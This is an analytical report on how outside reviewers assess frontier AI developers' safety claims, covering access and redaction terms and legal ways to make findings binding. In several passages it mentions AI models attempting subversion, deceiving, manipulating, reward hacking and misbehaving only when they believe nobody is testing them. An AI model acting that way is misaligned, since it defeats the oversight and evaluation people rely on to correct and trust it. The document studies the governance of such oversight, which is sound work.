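Apollo's assignment comes closest to directly testing safety claims, because OpenAI has specified the claims. Mowshowitz quotes four of them: that training did not give models an incentive for subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes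 a six-week review of whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (collecting the reward for a task without doing it as intended).

| Assessor | Scope | Contact with OpenAI staff | What OpenAI approves | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four claims about subversion; six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can ask for others | Staff contacts; OpenAI may also withhold information on technical, security or intellectual-property grounds | Two reports; OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
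| Goodfire | Monitoring, debugging and alignment of training runs | Unclear | Unclear | Goodfire will publish some findings, but mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run; a preliminary agreement also covers monitoring | Unclear | Access, resources and safety arrangements; METR sets its own priorities within them | OpenAI redacts confidential information first |
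| Transluce | OpenAI's internal alignment tests; six weeks from early December | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Transluce's embedded staff and any extra access | OpenAI may request redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |

Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed really able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, which discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI had the final say over much of what the assessors would investigate and had given each of them different terms. OpenAI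 acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was less expansive than the alignment assessment METR had proposed in October.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, wrote that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use, and that these were chosen because they matter most for assessing key safety claims.

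The critics are right on the narrow point that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, and the best evidence comes from one of the assessors. Transluce wrote that its access exceeds what outside evaluators have generally had but "is not comparable to" an employee's. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI linked the November agreements to the White House Accord without mentioning the pledge, and took this as a sign that the company was retreating from the stronger commitment to the weaker one.

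The assessments may still be useful. Apollo can probably make considerable progress on its four claims without reading anyone's Slack messages, because it will have training records, flagged behaviour and the models themselves. Narrow access is a bigger obstacle to finding problems that nobody thought to put in the contract. Von Arx argued for interviews on the grounds that employees can tell reviewers what they are missing, and an assessor who can speak only to people the developer selects is less likely to hear it.

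Goodfire seems to be the exception among the four, because the main audience for its work is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought the work resembled contract work for OpenAI. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The other three are more useful as independent checks on OpenAI's claims, though Goodfire's help with interpretability may make OpenAI's models safer.

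### A dispute over a redaction

Suppose Transluce concludes that one of OpenAI's tests for deception misses most of the deception it should catch, and supports this with a table of internal test results for a released model. Transluce must send its report to OpenAI before publishing it. OpenAI asks Transluce to remove the table because it contains non-public information, but Transluce thinks readers need it.

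Under its published terms, Transluce first takes the disagreement to its point of contact at OpenAI. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or approach the committee directly. If OpenAI's restrictions still require removing the table, Transluce publishes its conclusion without it and can disclose that the restrictions meaningfully affected the result. The committee receives the complete findings in any case.

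Only people at OpenAI or its foundation can settle the dispute, and Transluce's published terms don't provide for arbitration or any other outside decision. Transluce's remaining leverage is the gap in its report and its public complaint about that gap. METR and Redwood had much less leverage in the summer, when they could not disclose a redaction at all.

Transluce will also publish which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Without this term, OpenAI could avoid a visible redaction by denying Transluce access to a document.

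Apollo's agreement bars OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. The rule is sensible but probably hard to apply, because almost any damaging evidence from inside a company is also confidential, and OpenAI can honestly give that as its reason.

According to UA.News, Anthropic's agreement with METR instead lets the company request redactions only in narrowly defined categories, which include customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can publicly describe the kind of material Anthropic removed and argue that the removal was unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal the material. The narrow categories make this right useful because METR could report that Anthropic had removed a figure that fits none of them. Anthropic would find that specific accusation harder to dismiss than a general complaint about secrecy.

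Transluce will also test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its agreement bars it from publishing results about such models. OpenAI has said that the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. If Transluce finds the worst behaviour in an unreleased model, the Safety and Security Committee will learn about it but the public won't, even if Transluce makes a good case for publishing it.

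### A dispute over what an employee said

Apollo's terms also prohibit it from publishing information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

Apollo's third claim is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a model did so last spring. Apollo asks OpenAI for an attestation and can use the statement if OpenAI gives one. If OpenAI declines, Apollo presumably can't repeat what the engineer said. It can still look for the incident in the monitoring records and publish what it finds there, though OpenAI can ask for redactions. If the records are missing or outside the agreed scope, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how this limits its conclusion about the claim.

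OpenAI has a reasonable interest in this rule, because employees misremember, exaggerate and speculate about projects they don't work on, and a company may not want a stray remark printed as fact. But the rule also lets OpenAI decide whether to confirm testimony against itself. A reader who learns that OpenAI declined to attest to something can't tell whether the engineer was repeating a rumour or describing a serious incident.

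OpenAI says it has a process through which assessors can get statements from the company about things they have learned informally. Asking for such an attestation reveals to OpenAI that somebody talked, and if only a few approved employees work on the subject, the company may be able to guess who. Employees who are not on the approved list have even less privacy, because Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any of them, according to Boise State Public Radio. METR's October proposal had instead asked developers to allow private interviews with staff.

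Employees had a recent reason to be careful. News came out on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three AI safety specialists, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that OpenAI accused them of passing on sensitive information, including to an outside review group, without following the proper procedures. In a letter to OpenAI's board, the three said that they had acted within their duties and that their dismissal was terrible for those who remained. An OpenAI manager responded in an internal note that the company does not dismiss employees for raising concerns. The extract that reached the news agency AFP did not mention the alleged breach.

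The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI says the three broke rules that any company with secrets would need to enforce, while they say they lost their jobs over work they had the authority to do. Either way, an employee deciding whether to speak frankly to an assessor can see that a mistake about procedure could get them fired. The case is especially relevant to external review because Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

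After the November announcement, Korbak posted that embedded auditing would achieve its aims only if auditors actually got employee-level access, and he called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. He is not a neutral observer, but he knows how the company deals with reviewers. The Forum's letter offers little to someone in his position because its condition on retaliation protects evaluators and doesn't mention the employees who talk to them.

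### METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

In METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, published on 5 November, the reviewers saw much more than they could publish. McCandlish wrote, in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, that this work had begun well before the embedded programme and was separate from it.

METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff on an agreed range of topics. In a few cases it withheld information it considered too sensitive. According to Zvi, Anthropic could redact anything in the report in exchange for this access, but METR could disclose what level of access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended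 on the missing material.

METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had become roughly twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. The strongest public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, on which Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, and it attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI. It saw no significant obstacle that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, but it was not confident about this, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work.

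In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

The full report ran to about 100 pages before Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they concealed. According to METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch reprints in German in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together. METR concluded that the public would have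 to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal for questions this important.

The redactions matter more because the hidden evidence was ambiguous. Readers have to take METR's word for how it weighed conflicting signs, and other experts who saw the same evidence might have arrived at 1.4 or 2.5.

McCandlish gave two reasons for the redactions. He said the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right trade-off, but said the company was still assessing it.

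The second reason is serious, because anyone who finds METR's conclusion alarming should not want a recipe for acceleration in circulation. But both reasons apply to the same material, so an outsider can't tell whether a particular redaction protects the world or Anthropic's lead. Both reasons might also fall within the Forum's conditions, which allow redactions to protect intellectual property and public safety. Showing the full text to a few people outside the company would answer the roadmap objection without leaving METR as the only outside judge. Zvi suggested something like this when he endorsed the idea that Congress should subpoena Anthropic and read the whole report.

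Anthropic does not seem to have used its redactions to hide criticism. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August risk report. The public version put the speed-up at less than double, while the private version, which METR had also read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. Readers could not have discovered this discrepancy from the public report. Anthropic had the right to redact all of this non-public information but left it in, including the part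 that made its own report look worse.

Anthropic also let METR publish results for unreleased models, which Transluce may not do at OpenAI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. METR estimated an acceleration of 1.9 times, and said this was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had earlier reported alongside its Haiku 5.5 model because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet launched. Under a ban like the one on Transluce, METR would have had to leave those models out of its published estimate.

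It is unclear how much more METR could have published under the terms Anthropic accepted in October for the embedded programme. Data on computing power and algorithmic efficiency don't obviously fall into the categories of customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Yet three weeks after announcing those terms, Anthropic defended its decision to withhold details of what was driving its speed-up. Either METR's embedded team will be able to publish this kind of evidence, or those categories are wider than they look.

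## Ways to make a reviewer's finding binding

The evaluators now working with Anthropic and OpenAI can complain in public about a redaction, but their findings don't require either company to change a safety rating or delay a model. A company could try to make such findings binding through its published policy, a contract or its charter. A legislature could forbid companies to release a model without a favourable finding, or a public authority could adopt the finding as its own decision.

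### A promise in a published policy

Suppose the developer in the case of the disputed rating had written in its safety policy that it would not release a model if an outside reviewer found its evidence inadequate, and then released a model despite such a finding.

It is hard to think of anyone who could sue. A contract generally needs an exchange, in which each side gives or promises something in return for what it gets. The public gave the developer nothing in return for a sentence on its website. Courts sometimes enforce a one-sided promise if somebody reasonably relied on it and lost out, but an ordinary member of the public would struggle to show what they did differently because of a safety policy. (A company that misdescribes its own conduct may be liable for deception. That penalises the false statement and doesn't put the reviewer's finding into effect.)

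An easier option for the developer is to change the policy before breaking it. Under earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic committed to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels regardless of what its competitors did. It dropped that commitment in 2026, arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. That argument may be right, but a company that can amend its promises can drop one as soon as keeping it seems likely to hurt its business, which is when outsiders most need it to hold.

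American employment law suggests that even an exchange would not fully solve this. US courts have treated some company policies as contracts because employees work in return. In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell told its managers that it would find them other jobs if theirs disappeared, as long as no change materially affected its business plan. It ended the policy in 1992. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court held that an employer may end such an open-ended policy after a reasonable time, if it gives reasonable notice and does not interfere with benefits that employees have already earned. An AI developer could promise 90 days' notice of any change to its policy, which would rule out a quick amendment in the two weeks before a launch, but that promise would itself be part of the policy, so the developer might be able to change it too.

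### What a contract would need

The large customer in the invented case is better placed, since it has a contract to buy the model and can sue if the developer breaks the terms. Whether a lawsuit would achieve anything depends on how the contract is drafted.

| What the contract must settle | A term likely to fail | A term that could work in the disputed case |
|---|---|---|
| The question | "Is the model safe?" | "Do the developer's tests catch at least nine in ten models deliberately trained to misbehave only when they think nobody is testing them?" |
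| Who decides | "An independent expert" | A named reviewer, a named substitute, and someone to appoint a third if both refuse |
| The consequence | "The parties will discuss the finding in good faith" | The developer may not release the model to anyone until the answer is yes |
| Who can enforce | The reviewer, who isn't a party to the contract | The customer, and an independent trustee who can sue if the customer won't |
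| Amendment | "As the parties may agree" | No change without the trustee's consent, and none during a review |

The question in the right-hand column restates the reviewer's original objection so that a specialist can answer it by running an experiment. The figure of nine in ten is arbitrary, but the parties can agree on it beforehand and can't easily argue about it afterwards. This precision also narrows the finding, so a model could pass and still be dangerous for a reason nobody wrote into the contract.

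The consequence of an adverse finding is probably the hardest contract term to obtain. A customer will readily bargain for the right to refuse a model or get its money back, but it has much less reason to pay for a ban on sales to everyone else, and a developer would charge a great deal for one. Even if the contract included such a ban, American and English courts normally award money for a broken promise and order a party to keep it only if money would be inadequate. The contract can fix the sum in advance, but a court may refuse to enforce a sum out of proportion to the interest it protects, and that interest is small because a customer loses little when the developer sells the same model to somebody else.

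The trustee is included because the customer may want the model more than it wants the review. If the developer offers a discount for dropping the condition, the customer can accept, and nobody else can block the change. Under general American contract law, two parties can usually change a term meant to benefit a third party until that third party has relied on it, sued over it, or agreed to it at either party's request. The contract therefore has to rule out such changes expressly.

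### The panel that was to verify AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI made a similar arrangement for a claim about capability. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and licensed its technology, but the licence covered only technology that came before artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) collects the successive wordings of the clause that set this limit, and notes that a deal that depends on knowing when AGI has arrived needs a more concrete definition than the charter's.

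According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, Microsoft and OpenAI added a financial test of "Sufficient AGI" in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion. Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI was capable of generating the maximum profits its investors were entitled to, which for Microsoft came to $92 billion at the time. The board would be forecasting these profits, because the AI did not have to earn them first. OpenAI stood to gain from an optimistic forecast, but Microsoft was protected because it had to approve the method.

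Microsoft had some reason to want more protection than that. Windows Central's *OpenAI won't sever its ties with Microsoft even after declaring AGI* mentions claims that OpenAI planned to declare AGI prematurely on the basis of an AI coding agent.

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) announced in the same words that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would continue to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft would also keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property until AGI, and its Azure cloud service would remain the exclusive host of OpenAI's programming interface until then. Microsoft's licence to use OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032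 in any case and include models built after AGI.

So the consequence was clear, and one party had a strong reason to enforce it. It was much less clear, at least in public, what question had to be answered and who would answer it. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* criticised the companies for not saying who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant, and said their chief executives had shown in a joint podcast that they did not share a definition. The contract seems to have defined AGI, since the companies later referred to "the contractual definition of AGI", but they didn't publish that definition. According to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, such opaque terms, with so much money at stake, made a dispute almost inevitable.

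Nothing in the announcement allowed the panel to act before OpenAI made a declaration. This suited Microsoft, which worried that OpenAI would claim too much. For most safety claims, the worry is that a developer won't admit its model has crossed a dangerous threshold, because admitting it brings extra work. A panel that meets only when the developer announces a crossing would never examine a developer that wrongly kept quiet. A safety contract modelled on this clause would have to let the customer or the reviewer call the panel.

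The panel's role lasted about six months. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement with Microsoft saying that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged, as it announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement that limits the total amount OpenAI has to pay. OpenAI will keep sharing revenue at the old rate until the end of 2030, however far its technology advances. Microsoft's licence to models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The companies mentioned neither AGI nor the panel in this announcement.

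Willison, The Verge and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) all concluded that the clause no longer applied. They are almost certainly right about the revenue share, and also about the exclusive rights, which have already ended. It is less clear whether the clause still covers Microsoft's access to confidential research. Under the October terms, a panel's finding could have ended that access before 2030, and the April announcement didn't address it. The panel may remain in the contract for that one purpose, but its finding would then matter far less than before. Neither company had announced that the panel ever met.

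Microsoft could enforce the contract because it was a party to it and could read the terms. It also stood to lose a sum that a court could calculate, whereas a member of the public who thinks OpenAI has exaggerated its progress has no comparable loss and no contract to point to. But Microsoft was protecting its own revenue, and its stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI, worth about $135 billion, gave it good reasons not to fight. Directions on Microsoft recalls that Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing OpenAI's deal with Amazon but took no legal action. When a fixed stream of payments became more attractive than a verified date for AGI, the two companies changed the contract, and anyone else who had relied on the panel for an impartial verdict on AGI had no right to object.

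### Experts and arbitrators

The published terms do not specify what kind of decision the panel would have made. In an expert determination, the parties to a contract agree to accept a specialist's answer to a technical question. Buyers and sellers of companies often do this when they refer a disputed figure in the accounts to an accountant. The expert can usually investigate in their own way and need not hold a hearing. An arbitrator acts more like a judge, hearing both sides and deciding their legal rights.

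English courts are very reluctant to reopen an expert's answer, which generally binds the parties even if it is wrong. In *Jones v Sherwood Computer Services* (1989), accountants had determined the amount of certain sales under an agreement to buy a company's shares, and one side said they had got it wrong. The Court of Appeal held that a mistake was not enough to set the determination aside, because the accountants had done what the parties asked them to do. A court can intervene if there was fraud or collusion, or if the expert departed materially from the instructions, for instance by valuing the wrong shares.

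An arbitrator's award is also hard to overturn, and it is easier to enforce because it is backed by statutes and a treaty. The Federal Arbitration Act lets the winner in an American case ask a court to confirm the award, which then has the force of a judgment. A court can set the award aside only on narrow grounds, such as corruption, evident partiality or arbitrators exceeding their powers. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries must enforce foreign awards, with limited exceptions. No such treaty covers expert determinations, and if the loser refuses to comply with one, the winner normally has to sue for breach of contract. The winner should succeed quickly, but might need to sue separately in each country where the developer has assets.

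Expert determination and arbitration can be difficult to tell apart. In *Penton Business Media Holdings v. Informa* (2018), the Delaware Court of Chancery enforced a clause under which an accounting firm acted as "an expert and not an arbitrator", and so read the firm's authority narrowly. Other American courts have treated fairly similar clauses as arbitration. A developer and a customer should therefore state in their contract which they mean.

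In the invented case they might want both. An expert in testing is the right person to judge whether the tests catch nine models in ten, but an arbitrator or a court is better suited to deciding whether the developer broke the contract by releasing a slightly altered version under a new name, because that is a question about legal rights. The customer should think carefully before making the expert's answer final, though, since a mistaken "yes" would bind it as firmly as a mistaken "no" would bind the developer.

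### A power in the charter or a trust

A company can also bind itself through its charter. In Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are incorporated, a charter can limit what directors may do, and its provisions can depend on facts outside the charter, including a determination by another person or body. A developer's charter could probably bar it from releasing a model while a named reviewer's adverse finding stands.

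This would bind the company and its directors. Shareholders could ask a court to stop a release that broke the rule, but the reviewer and members of the public could not unless they held shares. Shareholders generally profit from a launch and may not want to stop it, so a developer that wanted the rule enforced would give a special share to a trust and let the trustees sue.

To change a charter, the board must propose an amendment and the shareholders must approve it. In a private company with a few large investors, this might take an afternoon, because Delaware lets shareholders act by written consent without a meeting unless the charter forbids it. The developer in the invented case could then remove the rule and still launch on time. A listed company normally has to send documents to its shareholders and hold a vote, which is hard to do in two weeks. Requiring a trust's consent to any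 amendment would stop the board and shareholders from removing the rule by themselves, provided that nobody can rewrite the trust. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of its stockholders could change its Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' agreement. There are also cruder ways to avoid the rule, such as having an affiliated company release the model when the charter restricts only the parent.

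When Delaware's attorney general announced in October 2025 that she would not oppose OpenAI's restructuring, she described the company's internal Safety and Security Committee as able to require safety measures, up to and including halting a release. The committee receives Transluce's complete findings. If it accepted an adverse finding and ordered a halt, OpenAI would have to obey. The finding itself would still be advice, and the committee could choose not to act on it.

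### A certificate before release

Under each of these arrangements, the developer chooses whether to take on the duty, but a legislature can impose one. The European Union does so for many products through notified bodies, organisations that national authorities designate to check whether products meet legal requirements. Many are private companies, and the manufacturers pay them.

The law can make a reviewer's finding binding by banning the sale of a product without the reviewer's certificate. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 does this for some devices. The maker of an ordinary bandage can usually declare for itself that the product complies, but the maker of a pacemaker must get a certificate from an outside reviewer, called a notified body, before putting it on the market. The notified body can refuse if it isn't satisfied with the evidence, and it can later suspend or withdraw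 a certificate it has granted. Selling the device without a certificate is illegal, and national authorities can order it off the market, so nobody has to sue the manufacturer to make the refusal effective.

Under a similar law for AI models, the developer in the disputed case would have a reason to look for a more sympathetic reviewer. The Medical Device Regulation makes this harder with rules an AI law could copy. A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose any earlier refusal when it applies to a new one. The manufacturer can still try to have its product reclassified into a category that needs no certificate, and a national authority can make an exception in the interest of public health. If an AI law covered only release, a developer could also keep using the model internally despite the reviewer's finding.

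This binding review also includes an advisory one. For certain high-risk devices, including the most dangerous class of implants, the notified body must submit its assessment of the clinical evidence, and a panel of independent experts may give an opinion on it. The notified body doesn't have to follow the opinion but must justify any departure from it. In effect, an organisation that can refuse the certificate has a duty to respond to the experts.

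The EU supervises notified bodies mainly by controlling who may be one. National authorities check their competence and independence and can take away their designation, but they don't normally approve each certificate. (The EU's AI Act uses notified bodies for some high-risk systems, but it does not require one to approve a general-purpose model before release.)

### American limits on private power

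Congress would find it harder to give a private reviewer the final decision. The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress and executive power to the president, and courts have read this as a rule against handing government power to private parties, called the private nondelegation doctrine.

The classic case on delegating regulatory power to private parties is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). A federal law let the producers of more than two-thirds of the nation's coal and the representatives of more than half the miners agree on maximum working hours that would bind the rest of the industry. Minimum wages were to be set in a similar way within each district. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave power to private people whose interests might well be opposed to those of the competitors they were regulating. An AI law that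 let a panel of leading developers veto a rival's model would raise much the same problem. Giving the veto to a nonprofit with no stake in the market would be easier to defend, though the nonprofit would still be a private body.

Congress tried again with a law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a government commission could approve, change or reject. The Court upheld the law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards were subordinate to the commission. Much of the later law depends on whether a private body is subordinate in this sense.

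FINRA is a private organisation that regulates American securities brokers under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage called Alpine Securities before the SEC had had the chance to review the expulsion. According to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, the court treated immediate expulsion differently from other sanctions because Alpine would have to close its securities-trading business, and a later ruling by the SEC could not reverse that.

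This ruling concerned a preliminary injunction, a temporary order, so the court judged only whether Alpine was likely to win. It let the rest of FINRA's proceeding continue, though one of the three judges would have gone further in Alpine's favour. Alpine asked the Supreme Court to take the case. FINRA and the federal government both opposed the petition, according to the Supreme Court's docket, *Alpine Securities Corporation, Petitioner v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, et al* (2025). On 2 June 2025 the justices declined to take the case, without deciding whether the appeals court was right.

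How far this reasoning would protect an AI developer is debatable. If a private reviewer delays one model for a month, the developer loses money but can still launch later and probably stays in business. An order to destroy the model, or a delay long enough to ruin a small company, looks much more like expulsion. In either case, a cautious legislature would have an agency review the private decision before it took effect, because a court might not wait to find out how much harm a later correction could undo.

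*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) shows how little the agency may need to do. American telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service, and a private company, the Universal Service Administrative Company, makes the projections that determine how much they owe. Notice & Comment's *What FCC v. Consumers’ Research Means* quotes Justice Kagan's statement of the issue, which was whether Congress had given away its power to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), or the FCC had given away its own to the private company. The Court found by six votes to three that neither had happened. According to SCOTUSblog's *Schools, Health & Libraries Broadband Coalition v. Consumers’ Research*, the FCC had kept all the decision-making authority and relied on the company "only for non-binding advice".

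The company's advice still has great practical force, because under the FCC's rules the projections count as approved if the FCC takes no action within 14 days. A lower court had objected that the FCC gave the figures too little scrutiny, but the Supreme Court reversed its judgment. Justice Jackson, who agreed with the result, doubted in a separate opinion whether the private nondelegation doctrine is a valid, independent doctrine. A future Court could be stricter, but for now an agency that has the power and the time to reject a private finding seems fairly safe from a challenge under that doctrine.

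An older American arrangement resembles a notified body. Since the 1930s, companies that offer shares to the public have generally had to file accounts certified by an independent accountant, so an accountant who refuses to sign can hold up the offering. The company can hire a different accountant, and the SEC decides whether the filing is acceptable. A law that required a favourable review from any qualified reviewer would probably be easier to defend in court than one that named a single private body, but it would also make it easier for a developer to try different reviewers until one gave a favourable review.

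### Adoption by a public authority

An agency can solve the constitutional problem by making the decision itself. In the invented case, the reviewer would send the agency its finding that the evidence for "very low" was inadequate. If the law gave the agency power over releases, the agency could adopt the finding and issue a binding order for the developer to wait. It could enforce the order with fines or through the courts.

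In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic says the best approach is likely to be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. It says that in the shorter run, independent bodies might enforce standards through voluntary mechanisms. These mechanisms would bind a developer only if they also included something like the contract terms above.

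Legislators would have to decide what happens if the agency does not respond to an adverse finding. Under a rule like the FCC's, the finding would take effect after 14 days, on the day the developer had planned to launch. If the finding instead lapsed, the developer could launch on schedule. The first rule is safer for the public, but it could bind the developer to a private decision that no official has examined. In that situation, the developer would have its best argument under the reasoning in the Alpine case.

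A developer could also try to persuade the agency not to adopt the finding, or challenge the order afterwards. American courts can set aside an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency failed to consider the evidence or explain its reasoning, so the agency would need to understand the reviewer's tests and see the same evidence, rather than just attach the report to its order. An agency that had only the public version of METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed would be missing most of the key evidence, and could not easily defend an order based on it unless it had the power to demand the unredacted text.

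## What happens when the last stage is optional

A developer and a reviewer can agree in advance how to settle their disagreements, with arbitration as the last stage. If one of them can decline arbitration, the dispute may end without a decision.

An outside judge could have helped settle a disagreement between OpenAI and Apollo in December 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole scope of the review as part of one model's training. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that this was only the initial access and that Meinke had misrepresented it. Chen said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. He also said the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, with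 transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused. Researchers at Nightingale expected Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

A neutral person with access to the agreement could probably have determined within days whether it covered more than one training run. Apollo had the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work in public, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the pilot. But readers of a public complaint couldn't see the contract, so they had to choose between two accounts of it.

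### From the first draft to an arbitrator

Suppose that in the invented case of the disputed rating, with two weeks left before release, the developer and the reviewer have a contract that sets out four stages:

1. Exchange of drafts (three days). The reviewer sends a draft, and the developer corrects factual errors and supplies evidence the reviewer missed.
2. Escalation (two days). The reviewer's director takes whatever is left to the developer's chief executive or a board committee.
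3. A second reviewer or a mediator (five days). A second reviewer repeats the disputed part of the work and gives an opinion. A mediator helps the two sides find a deal, usually without saying who is right.
4. Arbitration (four days). An arbitrator hears both sides and issues an award.

This schedule uses all 14 days and is optimistic, since METR and Anthropic spent 13 days on the draft stage alone in April 2026.

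The contract therefore also needs a rule for what applies while a dispute is unresolved. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for audits inside AI companies, would keep any constraints from an audit in force during an appeal. Under that rule, the developer in the invented case would want the dispute settled quickly. If it could release the model during the dispute, it would benefit from using all the time allowed at each stage, and the arbitrator would end up ruling on a model already on sale.

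### Existing agreements and proposals

No published agreement between a frontier developer and a safety reviewer appears to make mediation or arbitration the last stage of a dispute. The full contracts are private, so one of them might contain such a clause. Transluce can take its disputes with OpenAI as far as the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee can halt a release, but it oversees OpenAI and has no duty to rule for or against Transluce.

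Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration for audit disagreements that the normal exchange of drafts can't resolve, as long as it doesn't significantly delay or obstruct the audit. They would also send disputes over redactions to arbitration, or to a standard-setting body once one exists. They leave open whether a company could refuse to take part, which would greatly affect how much the proposal could achieve. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends "clear escalation mechanisms" and lists escalation among seven questions that anyone designing an embedded assessment must answer.

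*Comprehension Audits* describes appeals in more detail, but they stay inside the company. Staff whose work failed an audit, or their managers, could appeal to a review board, which would look at the notes or recording of the audit and usually meet both sides. The proposal also allows a fresh audit by a separate team.

The procedure closest to the four stages is in *AI Sandbox* (2026), a technical report on a shared testing environment in Finland. The report favours mediation, with arbitration or the courts as a fallback. The sandbox's steering group would issue only non-binding recommendations, to stay neutral. The procedure is meant for disputes between participants, for example over a licence, which are less contentious than disputes over whether a frontier model is dangerous.

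### Who can refuse

"Optional" can mean that both parties must agree to enter the last stage, that one party may insist on it, or that both must take part but may reject the result.

| Rule for the last stage | If both parties cooperate | If the developer doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Both must agree to enter | A settlement or an enforceable award | No award. The reviewer can sue if it has a legal claim; otherwise nobody resolves the dispute |
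| Either may insist | A settlement or an enforceable award | The arbitrator can proceed without the developer, and a court can enforce the award |
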